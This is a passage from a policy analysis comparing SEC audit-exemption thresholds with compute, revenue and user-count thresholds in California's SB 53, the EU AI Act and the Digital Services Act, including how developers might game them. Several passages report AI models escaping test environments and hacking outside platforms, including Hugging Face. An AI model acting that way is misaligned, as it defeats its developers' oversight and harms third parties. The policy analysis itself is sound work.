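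One advantage of the lag is that a developer knows its status at the start of the year. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must consider, when it reviews the definitions, whether developers can work out in advance if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Last year's revenue is a simple test that developers can apply in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to verify for private companies, which don't have to publish their accounts.

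### Why low revenue means less in AI

McCallen and colleagues found no evidence that the SEC's 2020 exemption for companies with revenue below $100 million made those companies' accounts worse. This finding does not necessarily support a revenue threshold for AI, because low revenue relates to the two risks in very different ways.

A company's accounts have to report its revenue correctly, so a company with few sales has fewer chances to make the errors that the attestation is meant to prevent.

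An AI model's complexity and its ability to find a flaw in a hospital's network don't depend on how much its developer has sold. Revenue roughly tracks harms that grow with the number of paying users, but a regulator can learn almost nothing from it about whether someone could steal the model, or whether the model might escape its developer's control during testing. A developer with no income may even have fewer people working on security.

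The SEC limits its low-revenue exemption to companies with a public float below $700 million, so a company that investors value highly needs the attestation even if it has no revenue. SB 53 has no such limit, so a developer worth $30 billion with revenue of $10 million is exempt from its heaviest duties, however much compute it has used. New York's original spending test would have covered that developer.

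The SEC's argument about cost does carry over to AI rules, since a16z also worries that compliance will take money away from a start-up's main work. That cost can justify lighter duties for a small developer, but it is not evidence that the developer's model is safe.

### Who counts as a user

A user count needs a definition of use. Under the Digital Services Act, someone who looks at content on a platform counts as an active user, even without registering or buying anything. For a search engine, the person must have entered a query and seen results. The law averages the count over six months, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, so a brief dip does little to bring a platform under the threshold of 45 million. A platform with 48 million users in each of five months would have to fall below 30 million in the sixth.

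The company makes the first count of its users. Amazon, for example, published a statement on February 17, 2023, that its European store had more than 45 million monthly users, according to the judgment in *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025). The Commission then uses the published figures to decide which services to designate.

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, accepted the number of visitors but disputed how many of them counted. It sells its own stock alongside goods from outside sellers, and only the outside sellers' part makes it a platform under the act. In early 2023 it reported about 83.3 million monthly users, according to Courthouse News, but it argued that only about 30 million should count, based on the value of the outside sellers' sales.

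The EU's General Court rejected this on September 3, 2025. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen outside sellers' products, so the Commission was entitled to treat all 83 million as having seen them, according to Euronews (2025). The ruling fits the definition better than Zalando's method. Someone who looks at coats from outside sellers and then buys Zalando's own shoes has seen the outside sellers' offers but adds nothing to their sales. The court's approach probably counts some people who saw no such offer, but it prevents a company from benefiting from its own lack of records.

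Zalando appealed on November 13, 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*). According to Brandstätter (2025), the company planned to argue that the ruling relies on a "severely flawed definition" of users and to contest who has to prove the number of users.

### Chatbots under the Digital Services Act

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in the Digital Services Act's strictest tier (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI had declared that the service passed 45 million users. The company has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

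OpenAI's published figure of 159.1 million covers only people who use ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that most people experience ChatGPT as a chat that does not necessarily search the web. The designation doesn't seem to separate the two functions. The Commission may never designate the chat function separately, but Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including it in OpenAI's risk assessment as a system related to search.

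The distinction doesn't affect whether ChatGPT is over the threshold, because its search users alone are three and a half times that number. But it could determine whether a smaller rival is over. A chatbot with 60 million monthly users in the EU, half of whom ever receive an answer drawn from the web, would have 30 million search users and be under the threshold if the company had records to prove it. Without those records, the Commission could use the reasoning from the Zalando case and count all 60 million.

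A chatbot company can also lower its user count in a way that Zalando could not. The model itself often decides whether to search the web or answer from what it learned in training. A developer near 45 million users could set the model to search less often and so reduce its official number of search users without losing any customers. The answers would be less up to date, which is a real drawback, and there is no public evidence that any developer has done this.

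User counts are less reliable when people use a model outside its developer's own products. When another company builds the model into an app, that company knows how many people use the app, but the developer may not. A developer that publishes a model for download can't count its users at all. The AI Act's test of 10,000 registered business users avoids some of this uncertainty because companies can count registrations, but it leaves out people who download a model without registering.

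User thresholds also take effect late. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and the strictest duties will apply more than four years later. Part of the delay came from deciding whether a chatbot is a search engine. But even a perfect count of users can begin only after release, so a user threshold cannot ensure that anyone tests a model beforehand.

### Should the law regulate developers or models?

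Revenue measures a company and training compute measures a model, so choosing between them as thresholds is partly choosing whether the law should regulate companies or models.

The case for regulating the developer is that many of the risks depend on how a company works. A thief may steal a model because the company guards it badly, or employees may give an unreleased model access to systems it should not reach. Rules that apply to the company can cover all its models, including those unknown outside it. Regulators also don't have to decide how much compute went into each new version, which is hard when developers build on one another's models. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90 percent of the cost of developing a model comes before the final training run, in experiments and failed attempts. They use their estimates to argue against regulating development, but the figure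 also supports regulating the developer. If it is right, a developer's total spending is a better measure of its capacity than any one model's training run.

The reply is that the harm comes from the model. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, good management at the company no longer controls what people do with it. A company-level test may also select the wrong companies. Out of Control cites a count of about 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. SB 53's compute test excludes nearly all of them. But if a supermarket chain trained a frontier model, it would have the full set of duties because of its grocery sales, while a start-up with an identical model would not. The chain's ability to pay could justify treating the two companies differently, but risk could not, because their models are the same.

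a16z would prefer to regulate neither and to punish harmful uses instead, as existing law already does when someone uses an image generator to produce child abuse material. That works where there is a user to punish. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, and in that case there may be no user who did anything wrong.

SB 53 largely regulates models, although it uses revenue to determine which developers have the heaviest duties. The safety framework and the risk summaries apply only to those developers' frontier models. A developer with $10 billion in revenue and one model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations therefore doesn't have to publish a risk assessment for a second model trained with 9 × 10²⁵, even if the second is more capable. Regulating developers would close that gap only if the duties covered all of a large developer's most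 capable models.

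## Whether the audit evidence carries over to AI

Nobody seems to have published a study that applies the section 404(b) findings to AI thresholds. Treating small public companies as a warning about AI developers is therefore an inference, and it rests on five premises:

- Complying costs enough to be worth avoiding.
- A firm can lower its measured size cheaply.
- Many firms or models are close to the threshold.
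- Staying below the threshold doesn't cost a firm what it most wants.
- Harm below the threshold resembles misstatements in how often it happens and how bad it gets.

The last premise concerns coverage gaps and the others concern gaming, so the evidence could carry over for one and fail for the other.

### What compliance costs a developer

The SEC estimates that an attestation costs $210,000 a year, which is 0.21 percent of revenue for a company with $100 million in revenue. No comparable figure seems to exist for what SB 53 or the EU AI Act costs a developer. The nearest official estimates are for other rules. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* gives one for the risk assessments that California requires of businesses that process personal information. The first-year total is $89 million to $354 million, depending on how many businesses the rule covers, and later years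 would cost 15 to 30 percent as much. The estimate values an hour of compliance work at $56.40, the average wage of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers.

A statewide total is little help in estimating the cost to a single AI company, but the hourly rate can be used for a rough guess. At that rate, ten people each working 2,000 hours a year would cost about $1.1 million. People who can test a frontier model earn far more than office staff, so the cost might be $5 million. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, those figures are 0.2 and 1 percent of revenue. As a share of revenue, the cost could therefore equal that of an attestation or be several times higher.

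A developer often saves much less than the full cost of compliance by keeping a model below a compute threshold. Once a large developer has one model above 10²⁶ operations, it needs a safety framework and has to send the state risk assessments, by default every three months, according to the National Law Review. Keeping its next model under the threshold saves only the extra work on that model. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue saves even less, because crossing the threshold subjects it only to the lighter duties.

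Firms may avoid a rule to keep information private as well as to save money. The European private firms that Bernard and colleagues studied avoided publishing an income statement more often than they avoided an audit. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which competitors can read and lawyers can search for promises the developer broke.

A developer could also avoid the duties by not complying with them, which would not show up as bunching below the threshold. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). For a company with $500 million in revenue, risking a fine might cost less than weakening a model to keep it below the threshold.

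The largest developers do not seem desperate to avoid AI rules. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after OpenAI's own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This is weak evidence about the burden on other developers, because OpenAI had a reputation to repair and a stricter law might hurt smaller rivals more.

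The incentive to stay below a threshold would grow if California adopted the recommendations it published in November 2026. According to the Governor of California, they include independent testing throughout a model's development and a state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. A developer might accept paperwork that costs $5 million but try much harder to avoid a limit on how it does research. If legislators tied such a cap to a compute threshold, that threshold would matter far more to developers than the $75 million line did to companies under Sarbanes-Oxley.

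### How cheaply a developer can change the number

A public company can lower its float by deciding that a 7 percent shareholder is an affiliate. AI developers have similar opportunities to lower their counted training compute, because they now do much of their work outside the main training run. When the EU drafted the AI Act, that run made up 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Epoch AI finds that rules often don't account for work developers have added since, such as building reward models, which grade another model's answers.

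A developer might use 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 1.5 × 10²⁵ to generate training text. The total, 1.1 × 10²⁶, is above California's threshold. SB 53 mentions the original training run and later modifications, but it does not mention synthetic data, as the EU's Recital 111 does. The developer's lawyers could therefore argue that only 9.5 × 10²⁵ counts, which would put the same model below the threshold.

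Accounting standards could reduce this freedom in how companies count compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for resolving the technical ambiguities, so that companies in different places would count the same way. Until regulators adopt similar standards, the premise that companies can easily control the measured quantity holds about as well for compute as for public float, at least for models within 10 or 20 percent of the threshold.

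Relabeling is also harder to catch in AI. Gao could compare a company's reported float with a benchmark built from ownership records and share prices. AI developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders usually have neither a reported figure to check nor records to check it against.

Revenue is much harder to adjust than compute. A user count can be as easy to adjust as compute if the law counts only people who use one feature, such as a chatbot's web search.

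### Too few models to count

Even if developers did hold models below a threshold, a bunching study would probably miss it. Dharmapala expected 1,121 firm-years just below $75 million and found an excess of 13.5 percent, or 151. Counts vary by chance, and when the expected count is *N*, the typical variation (the standard error) is about √*N*. Researchers usually want an excess of at least two standard errors before they dismiss chance as the explanation. An excess of 13.5 percent is that large only if:

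0.135 × *N* > 2 × √*N*

Dividing both sides by √*N* gives √*N* > 2 ÷ 0.135, or about 14.8, so *N* must be at least 220.

| Expected number just below the threshold | Extra cases if the excess is 13.5% | Extra cases needed to reach two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,121 | 151 | 67 |
| 220 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 7 | 14 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 |

The figure of 220 is a minimum because the formula treats the expected number as known, while Dharmapala had to estimate it from a fitted curve, which added uncertainty. The excess of 151 is 4.5 standard errors by the formula, but the published estimate of the implied cut in float, $1.2 million with a standard error of $0.5 million, is only 2.4 standard errors from zero. With that much uncertainty, a researcher would need nearly 800 expected observations rather than 220.

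Far fewer than 800 AI models will be near a threshold in the next few years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 developers will have trained 103 to 306 models above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, including 45 to 148 above the Californian threshold of 10²⁶. Subtracting the low figures from each other, and then the high ones, leaves very roughly 60 to 160 models between the two thresholds.

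Dharmapala's range of $66 million to $75 million covers the 12 percent just below the audit exemption threshold. The equivalent range for California's threshold is 8.8 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. If each doubling of compute between the two thresholds contains about the same number of models, this range would contain three to nine models.

If eight models are expected, an excess of 13.5 percent is one extra model. Chance would produce nine or more models about 40 percent of the time, so the extra one would be no evidence of gaming. The excess would reach two standard errors only with at least 14 models in the range.

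Widening the range to include every model within a factor of two of the threshold would raise the expected number to between 17 and 48, but most of the added models would be too far below the threshold for their developers to care about it.

The forecast may also be too low. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the European threshold within months. Epoch AI warns that its projections probably undercount models as a threshold falls further behind the frontier, because smaller models get less attention and their developers document them less often. In a bunching study, these missing records could hide a real excess of models just below the threshold if those models are the most likely to go unrecorded.

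Outsiders can't reliably tell whether even well-known models are above or below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In the forum thread started by backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 took fewer operations than that and that Mythos and Fable took more, but is undecided about Opus 5.0. A bunching study would need compute totals accurate to within a few percent.

A revenue threshold would give researchers even fewer observations. They would need frontier developers with sales between $440 million and $500 million, and in a given year there may be one or none.

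The absence of a cluster of AI models just below a threshold would therefore be almost no evidence about whether developers game thresholds. A very strong reaction could still be visible without statistics, as it was when Nvidia designed chips to fit under export limits. Documents could also reveal gaming. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report wrongdoing, and a single planning memo showing that a developer capped a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations "for legal reasons" would be better evidence than any count of models.

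### What a developer gives up

Shareholders want a higher share price, so a company that holds down its float gives up something valuable to keep the exemption. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that compute, by contrast, is a cost developers would like to reduce even without regulation. A developer can be pleased to use less compute as long as the model is good.

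Heim and Koessler reply that, with a given design and training method, less compute means a weaker model. How much that matters depends on how much compute the developer would otherwise have used. A developer that planned to use 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations but stops at 9.9 × 10²⁵ gives up about 18 percent of its training compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, that developer makes up the loss in about nine weeks, while one that had planned to use 10²⁷ operations and stopped at the same point would need more than two years.

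Nine weeks may be too long for a company racing a rival to release the best model but hardly matter to one that sells a cheap model for summarizing invoices. So the developers most likely to stay below the threshold are those that would have crossed it only slightly and aren't competing to be first. Unlike the leading developers, they resemble the companies that Dharmapala found willing to trim about $1 million from their float.

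Developers can stay below a compute threshold more easily because they can keep improving a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar techniques can improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Ordinary fine-tuning adds so little to total compute that a developer near the threshold can continue it with little risk of crossing. The developer still gives up some capability by staying below the threshold, because it could make the same improvements to a larger model.

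Some developers may prefer to be above the threshold. Dharmapala notes that companies could cluster just over $75 million if regulation made investors trust their accounts more. A hospital choosing an AI supplier might favor one the state classes as a frontier developer. This incentive is probably weak, because a smaller developer can publish a safety framework voluntarily.

The premise largely fails for a revenue threshold, because a developer that turns away paying customers to stay under $500 million gives up income it is in business to earn.

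### What would count as a restatement

Every public company has to correct a material error in its published accounts, whether or not an auditor attests to its controls. This let researchers study exempt companies by counting restatements on both sides of the threshold.

The nearest equivalent in AI is a mandatory incident report. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The duty does not depend on revenue, so in principle a researcher could compare developers above and below the $500 million threshold, as McCallen and colleagues compared companies around $100 million.

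No such comparison is possible for the compute threshold. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the legislature narrowed the bill to exclude models below the threshold, so a developer with only smaller models doesn't have to report incidents. Even frontier developers seem to be required to report only incidents that involve their frontier models. The EU also requires serious-incident reports only for models in its higher tier. A researcher would need the incidents missing from these records to measure the coverage gap.

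The public will see little of what developers do report. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymous yearly summary that combines all the incidents, so an outside researcher won't be able to tell whether an incident came from a company with $10 billion in revenue or one with $10 million. A financial restatement, by contrast, identifies the company, the year and the amount.

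The definition of a critical incident is also narrow. Pho reports that the state said the Hugging Face hack did not qualify, and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed the broader bill he vetoed in 2024. The governor's office now cites dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and it recommends wider reporting. If most of those cases fall outside the definition, the official count will miss many near-accidents that could show where a worse accident is likely.

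A low count of reported incidents at small AI developers would be hard to interpret. An independent auditor examines the accounts of even the smallest public company every year, so somebody other than management has a chance of finding an error. A small AI developer may have nobody checking for incidents, so a report of none could mean that its models are safe or that its staff didn't check the logs.

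### Average harm and rare disasters

Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so the float that exempts a company also limits what its outside investors can lose. Below the main threshold, that is less than $75 million. Employees and suppliers may also suffer losses, but the company's small size usually limits those too. Training compute does not limit harm in this way. If a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations helps someone shut down a power grid, the amount of damage depends on what the grid supplies.

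The studies of exempt companies measure typical outcomes, so they can miss a small chance of disaster. McCallen and colleagues, for example, found no rise in misstatements after the 2020 exemption. By a common rule of thumb, an event that never occurs in *n* observations could still have a true rate as high as 3 ÷ *n*.

Four years of data on the 358 companies that the SEC first expected to exempt in 2020 would cover 1,432 company-years. Even if none of those companies collapsed through fraud, the true rate could still be one collapse in every 477 company-years. If each collapse cost investors $500 million, the average loss would be about $1 million per company per year, roughly five times the cost of an attestation. The data would be consistent with either that loss or no loss.

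The problem is worse when a disaster is both rarer and larger. Suppose each exempt AI model causes $100,000 of ordinary damage a year and also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident. The expected cost of the accident is $1 million a year, ten times the ordinary damage. A researcher who followed 200 such models for five years would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no accident, and would then estimate the harm at $100,000 per model per year when the expected harm was $1.1 million.

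Defenders of compute thresholds can answer that the worst accidents require the most capable models, and that those models are mostly above the threshold. If so, the exempt models cause mainly ordinary damage, and average figures describe them fairly well. This argument is weaker now that Kaplan has disclosed that some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

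But the possibility of a disaster justifies extending a rule to smaller models only if the rule makes the disaster less likely, and a document that a developer writes about its own safety practices might not do that. In relying on such documents, SB 53 resembles the managers' own assessment under section 404(a) more than the outside auditor's check under section 404(b). Researchers at least have evidence that the auditors' checks led some companies to repair weak controls.

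California has moved closer to requiring an attestation. Governor Newsom recently signed one law that sets up a framework for independent organizations to assess AI models and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors. If the state makes these assessments compulsory, researchers could test whether outsiders find problems that developers missed. A few dozen assessments could be enough to show this, long before there were enough accidents to analyze.

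## Drafting choices that reduce gaming and gaps

A firm's gain from staying just under a threshold depends partly on how the rule is drafted, including how long the measurement period lasts and whose figures count. Securities regulators have used or proposed several ways to handle these details, and some AI laws contain similar provisions. There is little evidence that these provisions reduce gaming, because the SEC usually changed its rules to make them simpler or more stable and did not measure the effect on avoidance.

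### A lower line for leaving than for entering

Companies enter the audit requirement when their float reaches $75 million but leave it only at a lower line, which was $50 million for most of the rule's history and has been $60 million since 2020. If both lines were $75 million, a company at $76 million could escape the next June by trimming its float by little more than $1 million. It now has to cut more than $16 million, and few companies would shrink by a fifth to avoid a yearly cost of about $210,000.

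The SEC's own aim was a stable classification, and its 2020 rule in the Federal Register describes a simulation based on 20 years of market values, which stood in for float:

| Exit line as a share of the entry line | New entrants that leave after a year and return the year after | New entrants kept in the class although they spend the next two years below the entry line |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8–10% | None |
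| 80% | 5–6% | 1–2% |
| 60% | – | 4–6% |

The SEC chose 80 percent as a compromise. The simulation takes each company's market value as given, so it shows how often companies would change class by accident and leaves out any that manage their size.

A lower exit line also makes the first crossing more expensive. Suppose a company expects a float of $76 million this June and $70 million in each of the next four years. With a single line, it would pay $210,000 for one attestation. With an exit line of $60 million, it would pay $1.05 million for five. The lower exit line therefore discourages gaming by companies already above the threshold but encourages it among those that have never crossed. Companies that have never crossed account for most of the bunching that Dharmapala measured.

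A separate, lower threshold for leaving the rules is useful in AI law only for revenue and user counts, because a model's training compute never falls. SB 53 uses $500 million in revenue both to impose its heaviest duties and to lift them. A developer with $510 million in revenue one year and $490 million the next loses those duties and may regain them a year later. An exit threshold of $400 million would prevent this, but developers with shrinking sales would keep the duties for longer.

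### Averaging over days and years

Under the SEC's 2026 plan, a company would calculate its float from its average closing price over the last ten trading days of its second quarter. The manufacturer with 8 million outside shares at $9.40 shows how this averaging would work with today's $75 million threshold. If bad news lowers the price to $9.30 on the last day only, the one-day rule gives a float of $74.4 million, and the company is exempt. The ten-day average price is $9.39, which gives a float of $75.1 million and no exemption.

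The plan would still count the shares on a single day. A director who buys 50,000 shares on the last day of June would lower the float to $74.7 million, whatever happened to the price in the previous two weeks. The SEC has asked for comments on whether to average the number of shares too. The ten-day period is also short compared with the tactics researchers have found. If managers release bad news in May and the price stays low until July, the price would be low on all ten days.

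Under the plan's other safeguard, a company would change class only after two consecutive years on the other side of the line. In the SEC's example, a company has a float of $1.9 billion in 2025, $2.3 billion in 2026 and $1.9 billion in 2027. It stays exempt throughout and cannot enter the top class before the end of 2029. A company could create this pattern on purpose by keeping its float below the line every other year. Averaging the two years' floats would make that harder, since $2.3 billion and $1.9 billion average $2.1 billion, but one unusually good year could then bring a company into the class.

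The SEC regards the two-year test as a replacement for the lower exit threshold and thinks it would be easier to follow. It acknowledges that investors would wait an extra year for fuller disclosure from a growing company, and that a shrinking company would keep its duties for an extra year. Every company would have at least a year's notice of a change, which would help it plan for the cost but also help it avoid the cost.

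The Digital Services Act averages users over six months, and the Commission ends a designation only after a service has spent an uninterrupted year below the threshold. A test over several years would do more harm than good if applied to a fast-growing AI developer. The hypothetical start-up in an earlier section, whose revenue reached $622 million in 2027, becomes a large frontier developer in January 2028. A two-year test would delay that until 2029, and the company might have released several more generations of models by then.

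### Counting affiliates together

A company might escape a threshold by splitting into smaller companies. Securities law limits this by denying the low-revenue exemption to any subsidiary whose majority owner is too large to qualify as a smaller reporting company. When the SEC considered lifting this restriction, it found only one subsidiary that would have benefited. That finding is little evidence of whether the restriction deters anyone, because listing a subsidiary on the stock market costs far more than an attestation.

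A company can shrink its public float by calling a shareholder an affiliate. The SEC could replace the company's judgment about who is an affiliate with a fixed percentage, for instance by treating every holder of 10 percent or more as an affiliate and everyone else as an outsider. Companies could then no longer call a 7 percent holder an affiliate, but the rule would wrongly treat a 6 percent holder who chooses half the board as an outsider.

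SB 53 adds the revenue of affiliates to the developer's own but has no equally clear rule for compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and a sister company improves it with another 4 × 10²⁵. The model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, above California's threshold of 10²⁶, but neither company has used that much itself, so it is unclear whether either is a frontier developer. Legislators could close this gap by requiring that the compute of companies under common control be counted together.

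*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends counting all of a project's costs. Counting by project would also cover work split between two unrelated companies. But a small firm adapting a published model might have to find out how much compute went into it, and could take on duties because of work that others did years earlier. The law would have to define where a project ends.

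### Joining two measures with "and" or "or"

Since 2020, an established company has needed an attestation if its float is at least $75 million and its revenue is at least $100 million, or if its float is at least $700 million. The revenue requirement exempts companies with low sales, but the separate $700 million test still covers those in which investors have a lot of money at stake.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of each word. Suppose there are 100 AI developers. Six exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, four exceed only the compute threshold, ten only the revenue threshold, and 80 neither. Six developers have a dangerous model, three in the first group and one in each of the other groups. Complying costs $1 million a year.

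| Who must comply | Developers covered | Yearly cost | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those above the compute threshold | 10 | $10 million | 2 |
| Those above compute **and** revenue | 6 | $6 million | 3 |
| Those above compute **or** revenue | 20 | $20 million | 1 |

Adding a revenue test with "and" saves $4 million but leaves one more dangerous model uncovered. Adding it with "or" covers one more dangerous model but costs an extra $10 million, mostly for developers whose models are harmless.

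The choice between "and" and "or" also affects gaming. When a rule applies only to firms above both thresholds, a firm can escape it by staying below whichever is easier to avoid. A developer with $2 billion in sales will not turn customers away, but it may be willing to hold a model at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Under an "or" rule, the developer would still be covered because of its revenue.

The SEC's 2020 change is the best available test of an "and" rule. McCallen and colleagues found no sign that the newly exempt companies' accounts got worse. The SEC also found that revenue is steadier than market value, so fewer companies cross a revenue line by accident. Neither finding shows whether companies hold their revenue just under $100 million. The SEC's 2026 plan would return to a single float test because, the agency argues, more tests would add complexity without enough benefit.

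SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers that meet both its compute and revenue thresholds, and it has no equivalent of the $700 million override. Legislators could add one by withdrawing the revenue exemption from any developer that investors value above, say, $5 billion. But a private company's value is known only when it raises money, and even then the price may depend on special terms.

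### Duties that rise in steps

A firm has more reason to avoid a threshold when many duties begin there. If crossing a threshold costs a company $300,000 a year and staying below it costs $120,000, the company will stay below. If lawmakers spread the same duties over three thresholds, at $100,000 each, the company will comply at every one, because avoiding each would still cost $120,000. But a company that can stay below a threshold for $40,000 now has three to avoid instead of one. European private firms had separate thresholds for publishing an income statement and for an audit, and Bernard and colleagues found firms avoiding each.

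The SEC created a step of this kind in 2018, when it allowed lighter disclosure for companies with a float of up to $250 million but kept the attestation threshold at $75 million. Its staff saw signs of bunching below $75 million in annual reports filed that year, most of which covered 2017. A commissioner's analysis of 2017 data found none, but it used about half as many companies and left out those worth more than $150 million. A similar count for later years could show whether the smaller jump in duties reduced bunching, but it would be hard to interpret after 2020, when the low-revenue exemption gave many companies another way to avoid the attestation.

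Some duties are hard to split into lighter versions. When the SEC asked whether companies might need an attestation only every three years, the audit firms Crowe and KPMG replied that this would save little, because auditors rely on what they learned the year before. Having many steps also makes rules harder to apply. The SEC now has five overlapping classes of company, and it says companies often find it complex to work out which ones they belong to. Its 2026 plan would leave two main classes, but most of the remaining duties would then begin at $2 billion, giving companies near that line a stronger reason to stay below it.

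Both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act place basic duties on a wider group of developers and heavier ones on a smaller group. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), of the legal research organization Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), recommended this approach to a California working group on frontier AI in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*. They argue that disputes over where to put a threshold are often about its burden on one kind of company, and that lighter duties for that kind of company may be better than moving the threshold for everyone.

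### Indexing and review dates

Unlike the revenue limit for emerging growth companies, the two float lines do not rise with inflation. The SEC calculated that the $700 million line would be $1.15 billion today if it had risen with consumer prices since 2006, and $3.85 billion if it had risen with the S&P 500. The SEC proposed $2 billion, to restore the line's old share of the market. Even with an automatic formula, someone has to decide what the line should keep pace with.

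Leaving a threshold unchanged for decades can lead to a sudden jump. The 2026 plan would in effect raise the attestation threshold for established companies with substantial revenue from $75 million to $2 billion, almost 27-fold. Adjusting for consumer price inflation since 2006 would raise it only to about $123 million. Most of the increase is therefore a change of policy, which regular indexing would have made easier to recognize.

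Compute thresholds become outdated because developers learn to do more with each operation, and indexing to inflation would not correct for that. A formula could lower the threshold each year by the estimated gain in efficiency, but small errors in the estimate would compound. After three years, an estimate of threefold yearly progress would lower the threshold by a factor of 27, and an estimate of fourfold progress would lower it by a factor of 64. A scheduled review by people who can examine current models seems safer.

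Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. Without it, they argue, a law will soon stop covering the systems that legislators had in mind. A compute threshold can end up including large models that have proved harmless and missing small ones that have become dangerous. They point out that the final version of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, provided for no updating except an adjustment for inflation.

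The obvious objection to updating a threshold is that developers cannot plan around one that changes. A company might begin training a model in January with a budget of 8 × 10²⁵ operations, under California's threshold, and learn in June that the threshold has dropped to 5 × 10²⁵. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how an uncertain definition leads some companies to do more than the law requires out of caution and others to break it unintentionally. In their 2025 study, Erben and colleagues recommend regular reviews and remark that their own advice would probably have been different a year earlier. That is a good reason to update the rule, but also a reason for developers to worry about the next update.

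Arnold and Bernardo take the objection seriously and propose ways to limit the damage:

- reviews at fixed intervals, with a set procedure and advance notice;
- a purpose clause, which states what kind of model the law is meant to cover and so limits how far an update can go;
- a named agency with enough expertise and data to do the work.

Legislators could also apply a new threshold only to training runs that begin after its announcement. With these limits, the objection supports scheduling changes carefully but is a weak reason to avoid them. A fixed number would not give developers certainty anyway, because legislators can change the rest of the law. For example, the EU amended its AI Act in 2026, two years before the act takes full effect, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

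The two main AI laws differ in who can change their thresholds after a review. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission can change the EU's thresholds itself, while SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. California's Department of Technology can tell the legislature that the 10²⁶ threshold is out of date, but only a new law can change it. That requirement protects developers from an overreaching agency, but it also makes the threshold more likely to lag behind the technology.

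### Telling the public who is exempt

Since 2020, a company has had to tick a box on the cover of its annual report to show whether the report includes an auditor's attestation. The Government Accountability Office had suggested more prominent disclosure in 2013. Investors could already find this information in the report, but the SEC thought a box would make it easier to see and might encourage more exempt companies to buy an attestation.

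There is little sign that the box led more exempt companies to get attestations voluntarily. Voluntary attestations were about as rare in 2024 as before 2012, although the exempt group has changed since then. Investors may also use the information to pay less for the shares of companies without an attestation, which the voluntary rate would not show. The box costs companies almost nothing, so even a small benefit would justify it.

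SB 53 has no such box. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must publish some basic facts when it releases a model, and legislators could require it to add a line saying it is exempt from publishing a risk assessment. A hospital choosing a supplier would then know to ask for an assessment. Researchers could also count the developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold, which they cannot do now. The requirement would not help with models below the compute threshold. If it were extended to their developers, thousands of small firms might have to make a statement that few people would read.

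### Case-by-case decisions in the EU

Under section 404(b), a company with a float of $60 million is exempt even if the SEC suspects that its controls are poor. The AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A developer above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model, exceptionally, does not pose such a risk.

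Designation makes gaming the threshold less useful, because a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may get the full duties anyway. It can also close unintended gaps, such as when a small model is unexpectedly good at hacking. Rebuttal lets developers above the threshold show the Commission that their models are harmless, which makes a low threshold easier to accept. They have a strong incentive to send that evidence, but the Commission has to find dangerous models below the threshold itself, because their developers have no reason to report them.

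Designation takes staff. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers were about to begin, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If each designation occupied four people for three months, the whole unit could complete 36 a year if it did nothing else. A numerical threshold is therefore still necessary to sort the models first, and LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats compute as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. Arnold and Bernardo suggest pairing a compute threshold with capability tests and with exemptions that a model could earn later, for example after months of use without adding to a particular risk.

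The Commission can change the threshold, much as the SEC can redefine its classes of filer. The SEC did so in 2020 and has proposed to do so again.

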